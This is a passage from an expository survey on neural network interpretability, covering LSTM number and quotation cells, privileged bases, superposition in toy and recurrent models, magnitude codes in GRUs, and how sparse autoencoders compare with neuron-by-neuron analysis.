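This limit needn't apply to every LSTM. Sentences with this much nesting are rare in the training text, so a second store would have done little to improve the network's predictions during training. Lakretz and colleagues mention other networks that learned an artificial language with up to five levels of nesting and failed on deeper sentences. They conclude that the limit reflects the content of the training text.

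Lakretz and colleagues also tested whether people make the same kinds of errors as the network. Sixty-one Italian-speaking students read sentences one word at a time and reported any errors they noticed. As predicted, a difference in number between the two subjects caused more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one. The researchers also predicted that this effect on the inner verb would grow when another noun separated the verb from its subject, as it had in the network, but it didn't grow significantly. In the hardest sentences, people stayed slightly above chance. The researchers suggest that people may be able to track two long-distance dependencies, while the network can track only one.

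The students had advantages over the network, including instructions, 40 practice sentences and feedback after every answer. Lampinen (2024) criticises such comparisons in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* and reports that large language models given a simple prompt consistently outperformed the human results.

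## Why a network gives one feature its own cell and spreads another

The English LSTM stores the grammatical number of a distant subject in two cells, but spreads the number of the latest noun over at least ten. Nothing in its training specified either arrangement. Which one a network learns seems to depend on how its gates work, how often features are active together and how much capacity it has.

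### Why an LSTM's coordinates are special

Asking whether a unit is clean only makes sense if the architecture treats single units differently from arbitrary combinations of units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a coordinate system with this property a privileged basis. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input, don't have one. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M and building M⁻¹ into the next layer's weights would change what each coordinate holds but leave the model's predictions unchanged.

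The same trick fails for an LSTM's cell state, because the gates and tanh act on each coordinate separately. Suppose the forget gates keep cell 1 and erase cell 2. In coordinates rotated by 45°, the same step multiplies the old state by

$$R\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}R^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

where R is the rotation. Each new value now depends on both old ones. Forget gates can't do this, since each gate multiplies one cell by one number. Renumbering the cells or reversing their signs leaves the form of the computation intact, but a rotation like this one doesn't.

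Elhage and colleagues point out that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee clean units. An LSTM can still use two mixed cells as easily as two clean ones, so if training favours clean cells, something else in the computation must be the reason.

### One forget gate per cell

The following possible explanation is an inference from the LSTM's update equation, and no study of these cells appears to have proposed it.

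Two features stored in the same cell share its forget gate. Suppose a cell stores 0.5 for an open quotation plus a value for position in the line, which rises from 0 to 0.4 over each line. At the end of a full line inside a quotation, the cell holds 0.9. At the newline, the position value has to return to 0, so the cell should drop to 0.5. A forget gate of 0 would erase the open quotation along with the position. A gate of 5/9 would turn 0.9 into the correct 0.5, but outside a quotation it would turn 0.4 into 0.22 instead of 0. With separate cells, the position cell's forget gate can drop to 0 while the quotation cell's stays at 1.

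The network could still mix the two features by keeping the forget gate at 1 and adding −0.4 through the input gate. But the last line of a paragraph is usually short, so the right amount varies, and the network would need another record of the line position to calculate it. It could instead clear the cell and write the quotation back in from other cells. Both solutions introduce small errors, and the 230-character quotation in the 2015 paper is long enough to cross about three line ends.

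If this is right, features that the network has to keep and erase at different times should tend to get separate cells, while those that expire together, or that the network recomputes at every step, can share. The number units fit this pattern, since only they have to keep a subject's number while the network reads other nouns. This is weak support, however, because the pattern was already known and any well-chosen argument would have fit it.

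### What gates and timescales show

The gating argument holds only if gates open and close sharply. Karpathy and colleagues found that gates in the upper two layers of their three-layer LSTM were often near 0 or 1, while first-layer gates mostly had intermediate values. They saw this difference in all their models and wrote that they struggled to explain it. If the argument is right, clean, long-lived cells should be rarer in the first layer, but Karpathy and colleagues don't say which layers their pictured cells came from.

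Their threshold of 0.9 for counting a forget gate as open is also a low bar for a long memory. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, estimate a unit's timescale from its average forget gate f̄:

$$T = -\frac{1}{\ln \bar{f}}$$

The timescale T is the number of steps a stored value takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. With an average gate of 0.9, T is only 9.5 steps, so almost nothing would remain of a quotation mark by the end of a 70-character line.

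Most units in trained LSTMs have short timescales. Mahto and colleagues trained a word-level LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and fitted a curve to its units' timescales. By that curve, only about 3% of units have timescales above ten words. When they trained the same model on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before it, a narrow distribution around a very short timescale fitted better. So LSTMs seem to develop long timescales because of the structure of real text.

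*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* found a similar imbalance in the LSTM that contains the number units. Of the 635 units the researchers could measure, about 70% lost half the effect of earlier context in less than three words, and about 13% took more than seven. Unlike the formula above, this measure also captures information that cells preserve by passing it to one another. Few units hold anything long enough for two features to conflict over when to erase it, which may be one reason clean cells are rare.

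But the best-understood units in that LSTM didn't have the longest timescales. The syntax unit, 1150, had a timescale of about seven words and ranked only 64th. The number units had timescales of about three words and ranked around 129th, probably in part because they reset at each new subject.

Most units also showed little trace of the earlier context if it ended with a full stop. The network may therefore discard many features at the same time, at the end of a sentence. Features that are discarded together can share a cell without conflict, so the gating argument gives no reason to expect training to separate them.

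Mahto and colleagues also fixed the timescales of many units before training, so that more units had long memories. Different types of word then tended to pass through units with different timescales. Predictions improved most for rare words. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity for these words, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell by about 7%. This shows that an LSTM can sort information by how long it needs to keep it. But many units still share each timescale, and features with similar lifetimes can mix within those units.

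The closest match to the gating argument comes from gated recurrent units (GRUs), simpler networks with a single state vector and an update gate for each coordinate. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. In a network with 1,024 units, different groups of units closed their gates sharply at different positions and kept the values they held at that moment, so symbols that arrived at different times were stored in different units. A unit in such a group stores information about one position, but it needn't stand for any one symbol, because the whole group encodes which of 30 symbols was there.

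### Mixed units with and without superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Superposition makes at least some units polysemantic, but polysemantic units can also occur without it.

Cells A and B from the earlier example of a distributed code are such a case. Both mix a quotation signal with a line-position signal. There are only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are at right angles to each other and at 45° to the cells' axes. Rotating the coordinates by 45° would make each cell carry only one of the signals.

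No rotation can do that for three features in two dimensions. Suppose features X, Y and Z have unit-length directions 120° apart. To read a feature, the network projects its state onto that feature's direction, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active features | Reading of X | Reading of Y | Reading of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
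| X, Y and Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When X is active alone, its projection onto Y's direction is −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct answer, 0. When X and Y are both active, each reduces the other's value by 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel completely. The arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that polysemantic neurons in large language models don't by themselves imply superposition. The same goes for mixed cells in LSTMs. To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to show that an LSTM represents more features than it has dimensions.

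### Which features share a dimension

Elhage and colleagues studied when sharing pays, using networks small enough to analyse completely. A list of n features x passes through a bottleneck of m dimensions, and the network tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each feature is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1, and a sparse feature is zero most of the time. Each feature also has an importance, which multiplies its squared error in the loss.

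Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions to represent 20 features of decreasing importance. When all the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features were made sparser, it began to store additional ones in superposition, and the most important features were the last to share dimensions. Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition, however sparse the features were.

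Two features in one dimension show why both sparsity and importance matter. The network can drop one feature or store both in opposite directions, so that the dimension holds x₁ − x₂. The shared version is exact unless both features are active, in which case both readings are too low by the smaller of the two values. Let p be the probability that each feature is active, and I the importance of the less important feature divided by that of the other. With weights of ±1 and no bias in the shared version, a comparison of the average losses favours sharing when

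$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

If the features are equally important, sharing is better when each is active less than 57% of the time. If one is only a tenth as important, the limit falls to 16%, because sharing then risks errors on an important feature for a small gain on an unimportant one.

By this calculation, sparsity alone wouldn't give a quotation feature its own dimension. If a fifth of the text is inside quotations, and another feature is equally rare, sharing a dimension is better unless one feature matters over seven times as much as the other. A line count is different because it is always present. The calculation leaves out memory, though, which the gating argument addresses.

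Correlations also affect which features share. The toy networks tended to put features that often occur together at right angles, where they can't interfere. Features that never occur together tended to share a dimension, preferably in opposite directions. Some of the Italian LSTMs did something similar with grammatical number, using positive values of one unit for one number and negative values for the other. (Whether that counts as two features or as one feature with two values is a matter of definition.)

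*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model but gives every feature equal importance. Even then, the best solution can leave some features out, depending on the data and the number of dimensions. So a network can use superposition and still not represent every feature that might be useful.

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the bottleneck to study a privileged basis. With ten features and five neurons, many neurons each represented a single feature, and more of them became polysemantic as the features became sparser. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron. Finding a cell that cleanly tracks quotations therefore doesn't show that the rest of an LSTM is free of superposition.

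For each of these pictures, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss, though they say typical networks were often similar. They warn that the extra ReLU doesn't help this model, which leaves it unused where possible. They also warn that it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

### Superposition over time

The toy networks reconstruct their input at once, whereas a recurrent network also has to remember it. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, trained small recurrent networks without gates to reproduce each input after a delay of k steps. If the recurrence is linear, an input that arrived s steps ago lies along the direction

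$$w_s = W_h^{\,s} W_x$$

where W_x writes the input into the state and W_h updates the state at each step. The direction changes with the input's age, so a single feature needs k + 1 directions. If there are more of these than dimensions, they have to overlap, even though the network stores only one feature. Sharma and colleagues call this temporal superposition.

In one experiment, a network with two units and ReLU recurrence received five features of different importance. When it had to output them without delay, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. With a delay of one step, it kept three, and with longer delays it eventually kept only the most important one. It held each feature for the whole delay or dropped it completely, because a feature that fades before the network has to output it contributes nothing.

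ReLU also gives these networks a privileged basis, since it sets any negative value to zero at the next step. But in the single-feature experiments, the directions of inputs the network still needed often clustered where both units were positive. They didn't line up with the two units, so a privileged basis again did not produce clean units.

The delay task probably exaggerates the problem for a feature such as an open quotation. In that task, the network has to track an input's exact age to output it on time, but a quotation can close at any moment, so the network only has to track whether it is still open. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained with random delays held their activity steady instead of rotating it. An LSTM can do the same by keeping a forget gate near 1. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a count of features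 has to specify what the network must do with each one.

Sharma and colleagues tested simple recurrent networks and a basic state-space model with a linear recurrence and a nonlinear output. There appears to be no comparable work on LSTMs, so it is unknown whether their gates reduce superposition or only change which features share cells.

### The superposition catastrophe

An older line of research uses "superposition" in a different sense. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens when a network has several items active at once. Suppose three on-off units represent the word "cat" as 110, "dog" as 011 and "sun" as 101. Any two words together switch on all three units, and the resulting ambiguity about which pair is active is called the superposition catastrophe.

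The example has three words and three units, so it needn't involve superposition in Elhage's sense. If the units added their inputs, "cat" and "dog" would give 121 and "cat" and "sun" would give 211, so the two pairs could be told apart. Conversely, three features 120° apart in two dimensions are in superposition but cause no confusion while only one is active.

Bowers and colleagues' recurrent networks avoided the superposition catastrophe by using the letter and word units that Gale and colleagues contrast with AlexNet's. Networks that learned words one at a time lacked such units, and networks developed more of them when they had to hold more words at once. Both results agree with the toy models, in which features that are often active together tend to get separate dimensions. An LSTM reading *War and Peace* may similarly have to remember an open quotation, an open parenthesis and its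 place in the line at the same time.

However, holding several items doesn't always produce selective units. An earlier recurrent network by Botvinick and Plaut recalled lists of letters using a distributed code. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) followed up with networks of 200 hidden units, trained to recall lists of words made from three sounds each. Of 1,000 possible words, one network learned 30 and another 300. Both could recall lists of words they had learned, but only the one that had learned 300 could recall lists of new words.

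The researchers recorded from individual hidden units and removed them one at a time. They found localist units in networks that could recall new words, while those that couldn't relied on distributed codes. With 30 words, a network can perhaps learn enough about the combinations to avoid confusion, but with many possible words it needs a code that works for combinations it wasn't trained on. By that reasoning, varied text should encourage localist units more than repetitive text does, although nobody seems to have tested this in LSTMs.

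### Storing items by magnitude

All these accounts assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, whether along one unit or across several. Csordás and colleagues found an exception in their smallest GRUs, with 48 and 64 units. These networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded its position by the size of its contribution. A simplified version would store the sequence "b d a" as

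$$h = v_b + 0.1\,v_d + 0.01\,v_a$$

where each v is a symbol's direction. The largest contribution comes from "b", so the network outputs "b". It then receives "b" as its next input and subtracts v_b from the state, which leaves "d" as the largest contribution. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time.

To identify the code, they edited a network's state in a way that should replace particular symbols and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They compared three kinds of edit, based on a separate set of directions for each position, on directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and on magnitude.

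| Units in the network | Separate positions | Neighbouring pairs | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The magnitude edit also works in the largest networks, which store each position separately, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses a magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the way gates close one after another in those networks. The evidence for a magnitude code is stronger in the small networks because the other edits fail there. Their gates also close gradually and all together, so each new symbol contributes less than the last.

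A shortage of units may explain the difference. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, but 64 units allow only 64 directions at right angles to one another. A magnitude code needs only 30 directions. The small networks also learned to remove one item from shared units by subtracting it, which is the kind of workaround considered inefficient in the gating argument. That argument may therefore apply mainly to networks with more units than they need.

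A magnitude code would be hard to find in a passage coloured by each unit's value, because the earliest symbol would dominate that value and later ones would change the colour only slightly. Linear probes also failed to recover the whole sequence from the final state of the 64-unit networks.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can learn such codes, but they tested only GRUs. They point out that an onion representation suits items that the network retrieves in order or in reverse, and can't serve as a general memory. Nested brackets close in reverse order, so an LSTM might be able to store them this way. A quotation and a line can end in either order, which makes a magnitude code a poor fit for that pair.

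## From mixed cells to the case against neuron-by-neuron analysis

Magnitude codes are an exception to an assumption behind most later work on interpreting networks, which is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and then Anthropic built this assumption into an argument against analysing networks one neuron at a time:

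- Most neurons are polysemantic.
- Networks represent more features than they have neurons.
- Each feature is a direction, which usually involves many neurons.
- Researchers should therefore learn a network's directions from its activity and interpret those instead of its neurons.

The argument developed over several papers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. They still often found single neurons the most helpful unit to discuss, and after "thousands of hours" of studying them, they believed that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. They called their claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about biological cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

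Olah and colleagues saw polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a feature that cats and cars share. Such neurons make a network's wiring hard to follow, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for 25 connections between meanings.

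They also found a case in which the network seemed to create the mixture itself. A neuron in one layer detected cars by responding to windows above wheels, so the network evidently could separate cars from dogs. Yet the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

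Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) drew the stronger conclusion in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Anthropic's summary of the work describes learned features as "better units of analysis than individual neurons".

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. For each piece of text it reads, these neurons produce a list of 512 numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x as a combination of a few learned features and then tries to rebuild x from them:

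$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each entry of f is the activity of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction, which always has length 1. Training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second is an L1 penalty, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features at once. The main autoencoder in the study had 4,096 features and was trained on 8 billion activity vectors. Training uses no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

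The earlier example of three features 120° apart in two dimensions shows why the penalty helps. Let X have direction (1, 0) and Y have direction (−0.5, 0.87). If the autoencoder's directions lie along the two neurons' axes, rebuilding Y takes 0.5 of one and 0.87 of the other, for a penalty of 1.37λ. If it has a direction along Y, the penalty is only λ. Training therefore favours a separate direction for each of the three features, although there are only two neurons.

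The same arithmetic can also favour the wrong directions. Cells A and B from the earlier example of a distributed code hold (q + e)/2 and (q − e)/2, where q tracks quotations and e tracks line position. Since q and e are each +1 or −1, the pair (A, B) is always (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) or (−1, 0). With four directions along the cells' axes, each pair can be rebuilt from a single direction, for a penalty of λ. With separate directions for quotations and line position, both would be needed each time, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

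So the autoencoder would keep the mixed cells and only split each into a positive and a negative half, with meanings such as "inside a quotation near the end of a line". Biases change these figures but not the result, because a single direction for a combination never incurs a larger penalty than the separate directions it replaces.

Bricken and colleagues found many such combinations. One of their larger autoencoders had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. They acknowledged that the L1 penalty might be responsible, but thought the transformer probably represents some of these combinations. Predicting what follows "the" in a physics text takes more than adding the words that usually follow "the" to the words that are common in physics.

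### Unreadable units and mixed units

One neuron in the same transformer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To find out how interpretable the typical neuron was, Bricken and colleagues had one author rate neurons and learned features without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activity. The team considered scores above 8, out of a maximum of 14, quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

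A score of 0 shows that a neuron is hard to read, but not that it combines several nameable features. GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL have the same limitation. According to the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations captured over half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The other neurons could be mixed, or each could represent one thing that GPT-4 failed to describe. The post also cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. That study is better evidence of mixing because it identified the separate patterns.

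The LSTM studies support the claim that clean units are rare. Karpathy's 5% and Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's 16% both leave most cells uninterpreted. But an uninterpreted cell could mix nameable features, track one feature that nobody has thought of, hold a small part of a distributed code or contribute almost nothing. A few partly readable cells hint at mixing. For example, Dalvi and colleagues' "month" unit also responded to "presidential". None of these studies took a random sample of unreadable cells and listed what each one responded to.

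Even a confirmed mixture needn't result from superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model always predicts A's word correctly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. If it is on for A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. The average losses are

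$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The mixed neuron therefore predicts the next word better. The LSTMs that contain the famous cells were also trained to predict the next character or word, so the same training pressure could produce mixed cells in them when units are scarce.

A calculation can also require mixing. The post gives the example of a network that multiplies two inputs using

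$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

Its neurons respond to sums and differences of x and y, so a researcher who expects one neuron per input will think they are polysemantic, although the network represents only two quantities. The post's author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity, and has no clear demonstration of these alternatives in real models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) also describes superposition as one hypothesized cause.

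### Counting features

Researchers have to decide what counts as one feature before they can show that a network has more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, a property people can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred the last definition but admitted that it is slightly circular. It also defines features by the neurons dedicated to them, even though such neurons may exist only in a larger network that nobody has trained.

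The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on how many it has room for. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Some of these divisions are informative. One of the three base64 features responded to strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers hadn't looked for. But they accept that there may be no correct number of features. They chose to learn 4,096 directions from 512 neurons, so that number doesn't measure how many features the transformer represents.

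To show superposition in a layer of 650 cells, researchers would have to find more than 650 features that each have their own direction and can vary independently. None of the LSTM studies attempted such a count, and they named far fewer features than the networks had cells.

Csordás and colleagues' GRUs come closest. Those with 64 units could tell apart 270 combinations of symbol and position, which supports the idea that a network can distinguish more things than it has units. But they used a magnitude code, which counts against the idea that each of those things has its own direction.

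### The random-direction control

Much of the evidence from recurrent networks fits the view that features are directions. Linear probes can read many features from LSTMs, and Bau and colleagues found that removing a few directions did as much damage as removing many single units. But these results don't rule out that single cells are better than arbitrary directions.

A control for claims about interpretable neurons existed before the famous LSTM cells were reported. As *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* recounts, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in image networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. To run this control, researchers choose a random combination, or direction, rank inputs by how far the network's activity lies along it, and check whether the top inputs have something in common. If random directions look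 as interpretable as neurons, finding interpretable neurons isn't evidence that the network represents features in individual neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues got the same result with BERT, but it is less surprising there because the output of BERT's final layer closely resembles the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. An LSTM's cell state has a privileged basis, so a control on an LSTM could easily give a different result.

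Top examples can also make a random direction look readable when the neurons are clean. For example, a network might have 512 clean neurons, only one of which is active at a time, always with the value 1. In a random direction of length 1, the largest weight on any neuron will be about 0.13. The direction's top examples will all be ones where the neuron with that weight is active, so the direction will look as clean as the neuron. But if all the neurons are active equally often, that neuron accounts for less than 2% of the variance along the direction. Examples from the direction's whole range of values would show the difference.

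Ablation is another way to compare neurons with random directions. Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units from image networks lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did, so the units in those networks weren't arbitrary directions.

Neel Nanda repeated the sparse-autoencoder experiment on a different one-layer transformer. In comments published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, he reports that about 4% of the learned features could each be explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. Yet the features' weights had high kurtosis, meaning that a few were much larger than the rest. Random directions wouldn't have this pattern, so the features were still partly aligned with the neurons' axes.

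### What the later papers took from the LSTM work

Karpathy had already written that an LSTM's hidden state is "largely distributed", which resembles the later argument against neuron-by-neuron analysis. But the later papers cite the LSTM work mostly as evidence that individual neurons can be meaningful. Olah and colleagues list both Karpathy's 2015 paper and the sentiment-neuron paper among the studies of meaningful neurons. They list Donnelly and Roegiest's critique there too, and cite it again in a footnote for the view that researchers may have misunderstood neurons that seem interpretable. Their 44 references don't include the studies by Dalvi and colleagues or Lakretz and colleagues, which had much more evidence of distributed codes.

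Elhage and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues also cite work on recurrent networks, along with similar findings in image networks, as evidence that interpretable neurons exist. On superposition, Elhage and colleagues cite speculation in earlier interpretability papers, research on distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning, and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements.

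The researchers knew the LSTM work. Chris Olah, who wrote the 2015 LSTM tutorial, is an author of all three papers, and *Zoom In* thanks Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, two of the three people who reported the sentiment neuron. The citations suggest that the famous cells encouraged these researchers to look for meaning inside networks, but not that the rarity of such cells led to the case against neuron-by-neuron analysis.

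### Learned directions compared with neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared the 4,096 learned features with the transformer's 512 neurons in several ways:

| Measure | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Median human rating, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy at predicting which words a unit promotes (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the best match in a retrained transformer | 0.46 | 0.72 |

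The human ratings cover 412 ranges of activity from 162 neurons and features, and the feature score is the median over ranges. For the second row, Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a description of each unit and used it to guess which words the unit makes more likely.

They also examined a few features in detail. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active. Its false-alarm rate was therefore at most about 0.03%. Arabic script accounted for 25% of the cases where the feature was barely active and 98% of those where it was strongly active. The feature missed some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", which another feature responded to. Removing the Arabic-script feature made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic text.

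This feature was almost invisible in single neurons. Across the top 20 examples for all neurons, only one contained Arabic script. The neuron that best matched the feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

This is much better evidence than a coloured passage, but it has the same purpose as Karpathy's pictures. Bricken and colleagues call their detailed examples an "existence proof" and say they are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". The claim that the typical feature is readable depends instead on the ratings in the table, which come from one person, an author of the paper.

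### How common readable directions are

The share of interpretable features depends on which features are counted. Sparse autoencoders often learn a group of features that are almost never active. Bricken and colleagues believe these are a by-product of training and report that almost none are interpretable. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the features were this rare, and most of the rare ones pointed in nearly the same direction, which he couldn't interpret. If 90% of the other features were interpretable and none of the rare ones were, the share among all features would be below 45%.

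A description's score also depends on the text used to test it. In the automated test of Claude's descriptions, half of the examples came from places where the feature was active, although most features are inactive in nearly all ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples to reflect ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

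A small error rate can cause such a fall. Suppose a feature is active for one word in 1,000, and its description matches every such word but also 1% of the others. The feature will be active for only about 9% of the words the description matches. Bricken and colleagues argue that this weighting also rewards descriptions that nearly always predict zero, so neither version of the test is clearly correct.

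One control used a transformer whose weights had been shuffled, destroying what it had learned. Its features had a higher median automated score than the trained network's. Many responded to a single word or symbol, such as "file", which made them easy to describe. But people rated the trained network's features higher, and descriptions of the shuffled network's features were no better than chance at predicting which words those features promoted. A readable pattern of activity is therefore not enough to show that a network learned or uses a feature.

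Learned features do better in the comparison between retrained transformers, but that comparison is not entirely fair. Each feature could match any of 4,096 others, while each neuron had only 512 candidates. Features that respond to a single word would also match well in almost any network trained on the same text. A single unit can recur reliably too, as the long-range number unit did in 19 of 20 Italian LSTMs.

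### Whether the network uses learned directions

To measure how much of the transformer's behaviour the features capture, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's copy. They compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from setting all the neurons to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{copy}} - L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}$$

The main autoencoder recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because a network does unusually badly when all of its neurons are suddenly set to zero. Bricken and colleagues note that a transformer trained from scratch with far fewer neurons can reach similar percentages. The calculation also includes every feature, whether or not anyone can interpret it, so the 79% doesn't measure how much of the neurons' behavior people understand.

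Work from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed support to the case against neuron-by-neuron analysis. Solinsky and Pakhomov's sparse-autoencoder features for plural nouns passed a causal test similar to the one that identified the LSTM's number units. But *Do LLMs "Feel"?* links each emotion direction to a handful of neurons, which suggests that a few neurons may mostly produce a feature even when a direction describes it best.

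Directions also need the same controls as neurons, such as comparison with matched random removals, which greatly reduced the effect in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Learned features can also be redundant. Several responded to Arabic script, so removing only one could understate how much the transformer relies on the script.

### A sparse autoencoder for an LSTM

Bricken and colleagues name earlier applications of sparse coding only to word embeddings and transformers. Applying a sparse autoencoder to the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied would test the case against analysing single neurons on a network whose important cells are already known. If the autoencoder found directions that lay almost entirely along units 776 and 988, those cells would be the right units for long-distance grammatical number, regardless of the rest of the network. If it also divided each unreadable cell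 into several readable directions, and removing those directions had the expected effects, that would provide the evidence of mixing that the older studies lack.

Researchers would have to train the autoencoder separately on the stored values c and the visible values h. Features that stay active for a long time could also be a problem. A quotation feature that is on for a fifth of the text incurs the L1 penalty at every quoted character. If the autoencoder is large enough, it may replace that feature with many narrower ones, such as "a comma inside a quotation", even if the LSTM tracks quotations with a single cell.
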